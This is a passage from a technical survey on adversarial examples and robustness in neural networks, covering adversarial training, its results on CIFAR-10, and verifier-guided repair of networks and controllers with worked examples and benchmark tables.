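Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a way to do this. They train four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and check whether the adversarial change also affects their outputs. If it hardly does, they call the example an adversarial bug. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of bugs among successful PGD attacks fell quickly as the attack became stronger:

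| ε | Adversarial bugs |
| --- | --- |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Small attacks often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones nearly always exploit features that its copies share. Small random alterations, such as cropping and rotation, can test for this difference with less computation. They restored the correct label for about 86% of images built with Nakkiran's method, but ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time.

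The distinction affects the choice of repair. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that keep the loss low even when changed slightly, cut the share of bugs at ε = 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But it did not increase the size of the change needed to manipulate the shared features, which adversarial training increased about fourfold. These results depend on the assumption that copies of a network learn the same features, which Crawford and colleagues acknowledge may fail for some architectures and datasets.

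Researchers have not settled whether the shared features are real properties of the images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to learn from them without labels, for example by having a network fill in missing parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, data containing only non-robust features gave as little as 31% of the accuracy of normal images, while data containing only robust features always gave at least 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest instead that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose. Under either account, the network has learned what its training rewarded, and removing a few bad examples would not change that.

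### Looking for the cause inside the network

Recent work looks for the cause in how a network stores features. Many networks appear to represent a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that needs more features has to let some directions overlap. This is called superposition. The network's reading for feature j is then

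aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ · (overlap of i and j) over all other features i

where aⱼ is the strength of feature j itself. On normal inputs few features are present at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can raise many of them together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising every one by 0.1 adds 1 to the target's reading.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks that had to represent many classes in a narrow layer. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between features and compared it with the one PGD found. The two attacks pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. As the overlaps in different networks became more similar, the success rate of attacks transferred between them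 rose from 5% to 98%. Image classifiers with an added narrow layer showed the same structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small models, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a full-sized image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly. Nobody had a way to change superposition directly in such a network, so how much it contributes there remains unknown.

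An engineer can calculate the overlaps between classes from the weights of a classifier's last layer, which helps to explain why the classifier easily mistakes one class for another. But these overlaps also let the network represent more features than it has dimensions, and Gorton and Lewis point out that reducing them may reduce what the network can represent.

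## Retraining on adversarial examples

Adversarial training does not depend on a diagnosis. The engineer attacks the network throughout training and trains it on whatever the attacks find. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and biases, and the average is over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, as before, and the outer minimization is training. Ordinary training is the special case where S contains only δ = 0.

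A solution with a low enough inner maximum for an image would guarantee that the image is classified correctly. When the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, the correct label has a probability above one half, so if the maximum is below log 2, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the image.

### One training step

A training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack the current network on each image, usually with PGD from a random start.
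3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to θ, and update θ to lower it.

The attack on the next batch uses the updated network. Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although the attack would have produced different images for a different θ. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

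The two-neuron network shows why each update needs a new attack. Suppose an engineer trains only the weight that starts at −3, with a step size of 1 and the loss max(0, 0.1 − y), which is zero once y reaches 0.1. Each update then adds ReLU(x − 0.5) to the weight. One version uses a single stored counterexample, x = 0.9. The other runs a new attack from x = 0.6 before every update, and the attack always ends at x = 1.

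| Updates | Stored example: weight | y at 0.9 | y at 1 | Fresh attack: weight | y at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −2.6 | −0.04 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 0.12 | −0.1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | no change | 0.12 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |

Training on the stored example stops after two updates because the loss on that example is zero, but x = 1 still violates the property, and a new attack finds it immediately. Training on newly generated adversarial examples instead continues until the property holds on the whole interval.

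An image has thousands of pixel values instead of one input, so an attack can get around a repaired example in many more ways. Examples made for a different network are especially weak. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 86.0% accurate on PGD examples made for an ordinarily trained copy, but only 45.8% accurate on examples made for itself. They therefore do not consider training on other networks' examples an effective defence against an attacker with full access.

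Dreossi and colleagues improved their car detector by retraining it on stored failures, but they tested it on failures of the old detector, and each new search still found more failures. Old examples can be useful alongside new ones, as they were in training the SoundnessBench networks.

### Why training lowers an underestimate

PGD finds an allowed change, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss it reaches is at most the true maximum. The average loss that training lowers may therefore underestimate the average in the min-max problem, and a low value does not give the same guarantee.

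In the two-neuron network before training, the true maximum of the loss is 0.6, at x = 1. Three quarters of the attack's random starts end where the loss is zero and cause no update. The attack's average loss over all starts is 0.15.

The gap also appears on real images. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% under that attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one.

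Starting from a new random point each time an image is attacked helps, since a later attack may find a counterexample that an earlier one missed. But a counterexample that the attack practically never reaches has no effect on training, which is how those networks could keep their planted counterexamples. Training against proven bounds avoids this problem by lowering an overestimate of the worst case rather than relying on an attack to find it.

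### Results on CIFAR-10

Most published results concern CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, which lets an attack change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3% but raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference adversarial training makes in a smaller architecture. It reports figures for versions trained with and without adversarial examples, both attacked with Auto-PGD. The adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8/255.

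| ε in the test | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.01% or less | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.01% or less | 49.12% |
| 12/255 | – | 28.12% |
| 16/255 | – | 11.97% |

The best confirmed result at 8/255 is now 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.68% on unaltered images, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). RobustBench ranks this network first. The ranking's newest entry dates from 2024, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that nothing better exists, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still called the network the state of the art in October 2026.

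Training this network took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. It processed 500 million images, most of them drawn from a pool of 300 million that image generators had produced. CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training images.

The attack inside the training loop is the other large expense. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in forward passes. An ordinary training step costs about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. Theirs costs about 27:

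- 20 for an attack with ten steps
- 1 for the output on the unaltered image, which the attack needs
- 6 for the training loss, which combines the error on the original image with a penalty for any difference between the outputs on the original and altered images

To find out how far more computing would go, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the loss:

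L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and biases, D is the number of training images, and E is the floor, the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fitted exponents are 0.24 and 0.23. With the best balance between N and D, ten times as much computing removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10^30 operations, a billion times what their best network used, so they expect progress to come from better algorithms and architectures. The estimate assumes that the training method stays the same.

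A fault in the specification may account for part of the missing 10%. AutoAttack left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed the altered versions to three people and to GPT-4. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the object in the label, and some showed a different object. If the same people would label the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on the attacked images would also be about 90%. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The study is small and all three people belonged to the research team, but it suggests that ε = 8/255 is too large for some of these tiny pictures, since a classifier shouldn't have to keep the original label when the image no longer shows that object.

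### A record that did not last

Amini and colleagues reported a higher figure, 75.28%, after adding an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The operation replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. Small changes near the average then have no effect, which is the intended defence, but the gradient there is also zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients.

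Its tests nevertheless looked reassuring. An adaptive attack lowered the smaller network's accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% measured without the operation. Accuracy also improved under Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

RobustBench then ran Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient for the operation, the technique Athalye and colleagues had used against rounding. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's. The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network.

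### Catastrophic overfitting

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training, so using a single-step attack makes training faster, but Mądry and colleagues found that this fails for large ε. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full ε, so it produces a very restricted set of examples. A network can learn to classify those correctly and still be vulnerable to perturbations that move pixels by less than ε.

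*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results for four one-step methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12/255:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 80.23% | 0.00% |
| The same from a random start | 61.65% | 0.00% |
| The same with added noise | 62.56% | 30.17% |
| The paper's own method, which changes the distance measure for the step | 71.12% | 32.13% |

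The first network fails against a many-step attack, although it otherwise looks like the best of the four. Neither its ordinary accuracy nor a test with the one-step attack would reveal this failure, so anyone who trains a network with a one-step attack needs to test it with a many-step one.

### Robust overfitting

A similar problem develops more slowly in training with many steps. Engineers usually reduce the size of the weight updates at set points during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how accuracy on attacked test images jumps after the first reduction, then declines significantly as training continues. The network keeps improving on attacked training images, but the improvement no longer carries over to new ones.

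Robustness generalises less well than ordinary accuracy, even in the best networks. For one leading CIFAR-10 network, Amini and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.15% on unaltered training images and 93.27% on unaltered test images, a gap of about six percentage points. Under the Auto-PGD attack, accuracy was 93.44% on training images and 73.87% on test images, a gap of nearly 20 points. Most of this network's failures on attacked test images therefore come from poor generalisation rather than a poor fit to the training data, which may be why hundreds of millions of extra training images help.

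The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to keep the network from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the highest accuracy under attack. Amini and colleagues did this for their smaller networks but chose the epoch on the test images, which makes the reported accuracy slightly too high. Choosing it on a separate set of images would avoid this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that robust overfitting disappeared in its experiments when the attack and the training had separate objectives instead of sharing one loss.

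### Lower accuracy on unaltered images

Papers on adversarial training rarely say what the same architecture would achieve without it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for 186 networks listed by RobustBench. The table gives the average shortfall on unaltered images, in percentage points, for three of the four tests:

| Test | Networks | Below the best ordinary network | Below an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture |
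| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, although about half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The loss has shrunk on CIFAR-10, where the ten most robust networks average 93.65% accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary network.

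There are at least two reasons to expect retraining to lower accuracy on normal images somewhat. First, a boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn such a boundary and ended up giving every image the same label. Second, if Ilyas and colleagues are right that fragile features help to classify normal images, a network that stops using them loses useful information.

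### Changes that training did not cover

The min-max problem covers only changes in S. In Amini and colleagues' tests, doubling ε from the trained value of 8/255 cut accuracy from 49.12% to 11.97%. The same network was 59.98% accurate when changes were instead limited to a Euclidean distance of about 0.5. The 20 networks that RobustBench lists for that limit average 76.36%, according to Bunzel, though the leading one is a much larger network. So the protection carries over to another measure of distance, but probably not fully. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten RobustBench networks under three measures, also reports failures that testing under a single measure would miss.

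Making S larger is not a general solution. If an attack is allowed to change every pixel by more than half of the full range, it can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can label the result correctly.

### Language models

The inner maximum is harder to approximate for text than for images. A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No valid input lies between two tokens, so an attack cannot take small steps along a gradient as it does with pixels. It has to search through possible replacements, which takes a lot of computation to repeat for every training batch. A failed attack is also weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images, because the search may have been poor. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues noted that researchers were already discussing whether making such large models robust might be impractical or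 even futile.

One way to avoid searching over text is to change the model's internal activations, which are continuous. The inner loop searches for a small change to the activations that leads to an unwanted answer, and the outer loop trains the model to answer properly despite it. S then consists of changes to activations, but users supply text. Some changes in S may not correspond to any text, and some texts may produce activations outside S. A model that resists the changes used in training therefore has to be tested again with actual text.

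### What a fall in attack success means

Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Each of these is a confirmed counterexample to the specification. The attack found no counterexamples for the other 7,371 images. If future images come from the same source as the test images, the network's robust accuracy against this attack should be within about one percentage point of 73.71%. Sampling statistics cannot provide a similar margin for counterexamples that the attack missed.

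Those misses can be large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one network's accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. In a more extreme case, from *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), training a small classifier by reinforcement learning, with rewards in place of the usual loss, raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from about 5% to 56%. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, the ordinary network scored 15.42% and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 16.71%, so the advantage fell from about 51 points to about one. The limits on the two attacks probably differed, since the ordinary network did better under the supposedly stronger one.

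If attacks succeed less often after retraining, this shows only that these attacks, with these settings, now fail on more of the tested images. The counterexamples may have disappeared, moved further from the images, or become harder to find. Carlini and colleagues needed Reluplex to determine which, and could do so only for a few images on a very small network.

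## Repairing a network with counterexamples from a verifier

Adversarial training can end with counterexamples still in the network. Counterexample-guided repair ends only when a verifier has proved the property:

1. Run a verifier on the network. If it proves the property, stop.
2. If it returns a counterexample, add that input to a list.
3. Change the weights so that the network meets the output condition on every input in the list, then return to step 1.

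Boetius and colleagues write the goal as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ), subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for all x in X

Here θ again stands for the weights and biases, and g is negative exactly when the output at x violates the property. J measures how badly the network performs its ordinary task, for example by its training loss or its distance from the original weights. Without J, a useless network that outputs 1 for every input would count as a repair, because it keeps y above 0.

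X contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. Step 3 solves an easier problem with constraints only for the inputs in the list. If the best solution to the easier problem passes the verifier, it is also the best solution to the full problem, since adding constraints cannot lower the minimum of J. In practice, training finds only a local minimum, so the repaired network may not be the best possible.

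Repair is probably harder than verification, because it requires deciding whether there are weights for which no violating input exists, whereas verification only requires deciding whether a violating input exists for the current weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies a version of repair that can change at most k weights. If the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem lies in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that contains NP, and the paper conjectures that it is as hard as any problem in that class.

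### Repairing the two-neuron network

Let w stand for the output weight 3 in the two-neuron network:

y = 1 − w·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5·ReLU(−x)

Suppose the verifier returns x = 0.9. The output there is 1 − 0.4w, so any w below 2.5 removes this counterexample. An engineer who chooses 2.4 will find that the network still fails at x = 1:

| w | y at 0.9 | y at 1 | Remaining counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
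| 3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 5/6 to 1 |
| 2.4 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 11/12 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | none |

The counterexample that violates the property most is x = 1, where y = 1 − 0.5w. Removing it requires w < 2, which also removes all the others. With w = 1.5, for example, the verifier can prove the property.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

Pulina and Tacchella automated this kind of loop in 2010. Their verifier checked a simplified model of the robot-arm network, so some of its counterexamples were spurious, and they retrained on those too. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* explains that they did so because a weak spot in the simplified model may point to a hidden one in the network. Retraining brought the network's outputs closer to the safe range. Repeated retraining was practical because the tiny network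 had only 141 training examples and trained in less than a second.

To retrain on a counterexample, an engineer needs the correct output for it, but a verifier shows only that the current output is wrong. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) points out that getting the correct outputs may mean collecting more data. Later systems derive them from the specification instead.

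*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents Ouroboros, which is designed for networks inside databases and operating systems. In one application, a network predicts where a key sits in a sorted database. The prediction must be within 1,000 places of the right position, even for keys that the database does not contain. Because the keys are in order, a missing key's neighbours determine its correct position, which serves as its label. Some specifications only limit the output. If the output must stay below 10, for example, Ouroboros adds max(f(x) − 10, 0) to the loss, which needs no label.

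Ouroboros also speeds up the loop in two ways. Its verifier continues after the first violation and returns counterexamples from several parts of the input set, and Ouroboros samples more training points around them. Before each new verification, it tests the network on counterexamples from earlier rounds. If the network fails, Ouroboros retrains it before running the verifier.

| What the network predicts | Ordinary training | Simple repair loop | Ouroboros | Test accuracy: ordinary network | Test accuracy: verified network |
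| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of a key in a database | 34 s | 47 s | 47 s | – | – |
| How long a program will use a piece of memory | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| Number of rows a database query will return | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Whether a storage request will be slow | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Whether an item belongs to a set | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9% | 99.5% |

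Verification reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, but the networks are small and have at most 13 inputs. The last property is also weaker than the others, since it allows a false-positive rate of up to 2.5%.

In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) label each counterexample with the allowed output closest to the network's wrong output. In their example, the output must be at most 0 whenever the input is at most 0, but the network outputs 10 at x = −3. The closest allowed output is 0, so they add the pair (−3, 0) to the training data. They also add random points around this pair that satisfy the property, then train a new network from random weights.

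They tested the method on networks that score how appropriate eight actions are for a household robot. One property requires mopping the floor to have the lowest score whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. Another requires that mopping close to a person never score higher than mopping close to an animal. For each property, they tried five architectures with three learning rates each, and the loop ended with a proof every time.

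The property about children took 16 to 65 rounds and hardly changed the error on test data. The comparison took 2 to 136 rounds. In its three longest runs, the mean squared error rose from 0.06 to between 0.105 and 0.161. Those runs added between 29,342 and 118,480 corrected points to an original training set of 8,840. The error probably rose because the network was learning mostly from artificial data.

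### Penalising violations

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, avoid labels altogether by adding a penalty to the original training loss L for each counterexample xᵢ:

L(θ) + the sum of μᵢ · max(0, −g(θ, xᵢ))

Each penalty is zero once the network satisfies the property at the counterexample xᵢ. Each weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training fails to remove its counterexample. The formula keeps the original loss, which discourages changes that reduce accuracy elsewhere.

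SpecRepair searches for counterexamples with a falsifier, a general-purpose optimiser that needs only the network's outputs. It calls the verifier when this search finds nothing, and resumes training if the verifier finds a counterexample.

It is unclear whether penalties work better than added data. Wei and colleagues compared the two on one database index, using a penalty based on the verifier's bounds instead of individual counterexamples. Added data gave a verified network in four hours, while the penalty had not produced one after 24. They argue that added data suits networks with few inputs, where useful points are easier to find.

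### Solving for new weights

A solver can also calculate the new weights directly. For a fixed input, the network's output is an affine function of the weights in its last layer, such as 1 − 0.4w at x = 0.9. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to those weights that removes a given list of counterexamples. Changing an earlier layer is harder because the ReLUs after it may switch state, which forces the solver to split cases again.

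Goldberger and colleagues took this approach in 2020, using the verifier Marabou to search for a minimal change to the weights. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with this method and two others. One was nRepair, by Dong and colleagues, which leaves the network alone and sends violating inputs to an altered copy. The other was DL2, by Fischer and colleagues, which adds logical constraints to the training loss but gives no guarantee. The comparison used 36 repair tasks on ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of three hours each:

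| Method | Successful repairs | Median agreement with the original advice | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | timed out |

The third column gives the share of randomly sampled inputs on which the repaired network gave the same advice as the original. SpecRepair's median doesn't reflect one network that passed the verifier after repair but agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs. The repair had changed its scores by just 0.15 on average, so the original scores were presumably so close that small changes altered which advice had the lowest score. When Boetius and colleagues later repaired the same original network using only counterexamples from a verifier, the repaired network agreed with the original on 99.5% of inputs.

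Of the 36 tasks, 33 concerned property 2, which Katz and colleagues had found too strict. The tasks are therefore a fair test of the repair methods, but the results do not show that the repaired networks are safer.

In 100 separate repairs of a digit classifier, each for a single image, SpecRepair always made the network robust for the chosen image. Median accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.0%. When it repaired the network for ten images at once, accuracy fell to 93.1%. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DL2 succeeded more often, in all 100 repairs compared with 88 for SpecRepair, but SpecRepair's networks were more accurate.

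### Guaranteed fixes for points and regions

Some methods need no loop because they solve for weights that satisfy the property on a chosen set of points or on a whole region. The two-neuron network shows how checking two points can prove the property for a whole region. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, its graph is a straight line, so y is positive throughout if it is positive at both ends. At x = 0.5, y is 1 for any w, and at x = 1, y is positive if w is below 2.

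With more inputs, a region can contain a huge number of flat pieces, each with many corners. Boetius and colleagues note that a 2021 method by Sotoudeh and Thakur guarantees that repair will end and be optimal, but works only for two-dimensional sets of inputs. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* adds that such methods require piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU.

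The guarantee covers only the chosen points or region, and the same change of weights can create new errors elsewhere. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tries to limit these errors with patches, small functions of the input that correct the network's output. It trains a patch for a robustness region by computing a bound on the violation over the region and adjusting the patch to lower that bound. However, if an adversarial example lies outside every known region, the method may infer the wrong property for it and apply an unsuitable patch, which can make the network less accurate.

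Rounding can also undo a repair. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. In the two-neuron network, w = 1.99 satisfies the property, but rounding it to one decimal place gives w = 2, which violates the property because y is then 0 at x = 1. The verifier therefore has to check the rounded weights.

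### Does the loop always end?

Each round of repair removes the counterexamples found so far, but the new weights may create others. Boetius and colleagues proved when the loop must end and when it can run forever. Their positive results assume that the verifier always returns the most violating counterexample:

| Model | Allowed inputs | Does the loop end? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | A bounded region with flat sides | Always |
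| Single ReLU neuron or linear classifier | A box | Always, if the verifier chooses corners when there is a tie |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Not always |
| Neural network | Bounded | Unknown |

For a linear model, the worst violation always occurs at a corner of the allowed set. There are finitely many corners, and step 3 prevents a repaired corner from failing again, so the loop must eventually run out of counterexamples. A single neuron's output only rises or only falls as any one input increases, so its worst violation also occurs at a corner.

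With unbounded inputs, the loop can chase counterexamples towards infinity. In one of Boetius and colleagues' examples, the network has one adjustable number θ, and the property requires

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1 ≥ 0 for every real number x

The cost J is ReLU(−θ), which is zero unless θ is negative. Suppose θ starts at 1. The verifier returns x = 1, where the left-hand side is −1. Removing this counterexample while keeping J = 0 requires θ ≥ 2, so the loop sets θ = 2. The verifier then returns x = 2, the loop sets θ = 3, and so on. The value θ = −1 satisfies the property for every x, but it gives J = 1, so the loop never sets θ to −1.

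Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, and Boetius and colleagues showed that this can prevent even a linear model from being repaired. Their model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1. The output must be at least 0, and J is the size of θ. The correct answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, suppose the verifier's Nth counterexample is

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

The cheapest repair sets θ equal to the latest counterexample:

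| Round | Counterexample and new θ |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| 10 | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 |
| 100 | 25/51 ≈ 0.490 |

Every counterexample is genuine, but θ never exceeds 1/2. If the verifier returned the worst violation, x = 1, the loop would finish after one repair.

The most important case in practice, a neural network with bounded inputs, is still open. The worst violation can lie anywhere in the set and can move whenever the weights change, so the argument about corners fails. The counterexamples cannot run off to infinity either, which rules out the construction for unbounded inputs. No later paper seems to have settled the question, although two papers report guarantees for related loops under extra assumptions:

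- *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) describes methods that guarantee an end when the set of acceptable parameters is convex.
- *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that its repair procedure ends if, among other conditions, the verifier looks only a fixed number of time steps ahead.

Zavatteri and colleagues argue from learning theory that their loop ends with high probability. That argument is doubtful because the theory assumes training examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas a verifier picks its counterexamples according to the current network. The theory also allows a small error, but the loop ends only when there are no errors.

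The loop must end if each repair leaves a safety margin and g changes at a limited rate. Suppose each repair makes g at least m > 0 at every stored counterexample, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs for every network in the loop. Any new counterexample must then be more than m/L away from all earlier ones, and a bounded set of inputs has room for only finitely many points that far apart. In the example with output θ − x, L is 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows at most 100 counterexamples.

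For a neural network, however, L may grow without limit as the weights change, and training may fail to achieve the margin. Even if L is fixed, the number of points that fit into a 784-dimensional set is far too large to be a useful bound.

### Worst or first counterexample?

In theory, it is better to use the counterexamples that violate the specification most, but they take longer to find. Boetius and colleagues modified the verifier ERAN so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst one. They compared the two versions on 50 repairs of a digit classifier, each for 25 images, and on 34 ACAS Xu networks.

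Using the worst counterexamples reduced the number of rounds in 56% of the digit repairs and 79% of the ACAS Xu repairs. But each round took much longer, so stopping at the first counterexample was faster overall in 86% of the digit repairs and 97% of the ACAS Xu repairs. Stopping at the first counterexample also repaired every network within three hours, while the search for the worst violation timed out on some. Accuracy was almost the same either way. When repairs failed, the cause was a time-out or a training step that could not remove the counterexamples, never an endless series of rounds. The theorem describes what an unlucky sequence of counterexamples can do, but verifiers apparently rarely produce such sequences in practice.

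They then searched for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, an adversarial attack, and called the verifier only when the attack failed. On the digit classifier, the attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier and could find larger violations. This combination was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs, while the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. The verifier often found further counterexamples after the attack could find no more, so several more rounds followed.

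The best falsifier depends on the network. On the ACAS Xu networks, gradient attacks generally found no counterexamples. SpecRepair's optimiser did find them and was about ten times as fast as the verifier, but it sometimes made the final verification slower. It gave no advantage for digit recognition because its running time grows exponentially with the number of network inputs.

For linear models, the theory led Boetius and colleagues to a better method, which writes down the constraints for all the corners at once and solves for the best weights without a loop. They tested it on linear models that predict positions in a database. With a maximum error of 100 places, 72% of the models met the specification, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for an earlier version of Ouroboros. The direct method finds a solution whenever one exists, so no weights would bring the other 28% within that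 limit. The two loop-based methods were at some disadvantage because Boetius and colleagues limited them to two and five rounds.

### Controllers with certificates

A controller network steers a physical system, such as a drone, by choosing an action at every moment. Each action affects the next state, so a property of one output does not show that the system will stay safe. Engineers therefore often train a second function, called a certificate, along with the controller. A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease with every step:

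V(next state) < V(current state)

If this holds throughout a suitable region around the target, the system settles at the target. A barrier certificate instead separates the starting states from the unsafe ones with a boundary the system cannot cross. In both cases, a counterexample is a state where the certificate's conditions fail, and the repair loop can change the controller, the certificate or both.

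*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains the controller and certificate networks together until the loss is zero, then runs the verifier Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the method adds several nearby points to the training data and retrains, so that the networks learn to behave well around the counterexample rather than overfit to that one state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes successful uses of the same loop for many kinds of certificate, even though the learner is imprecise and the verifier is exact.

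Gradient attacks can do most of the searching for counterexamples. Yang and colleagues used them in 2024 while training controllers with Lyapunov functions, and left the final proof to a verifier. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver for both tasks, and shows that a proof can take much longer than finding a violation. Its network approximates a function that describes which states a system can reach. Proving that the training loss stayed below 0.3 everywhere took 1,367 seconds. When the limit was 0.27, the solver found a counterexample in 22 seconds. Training then resumed with 10% of the samples drawn from near the counterexample. By the fifth round the limit was 0.2187, and the solver took 237 seconds to find a violation.

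A verifier can also return whole regions where the conditions fail, rather than single points, as in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026). For a pendulum, this approach led to a verified certificate after an average of 1,563 training iterations, compared with 1,934 when the counterexamples came from random sampling. The random runs varied by about 500 iterations, so this result alone is weak evidence, but the paper reports larger benefits on harder tasks.

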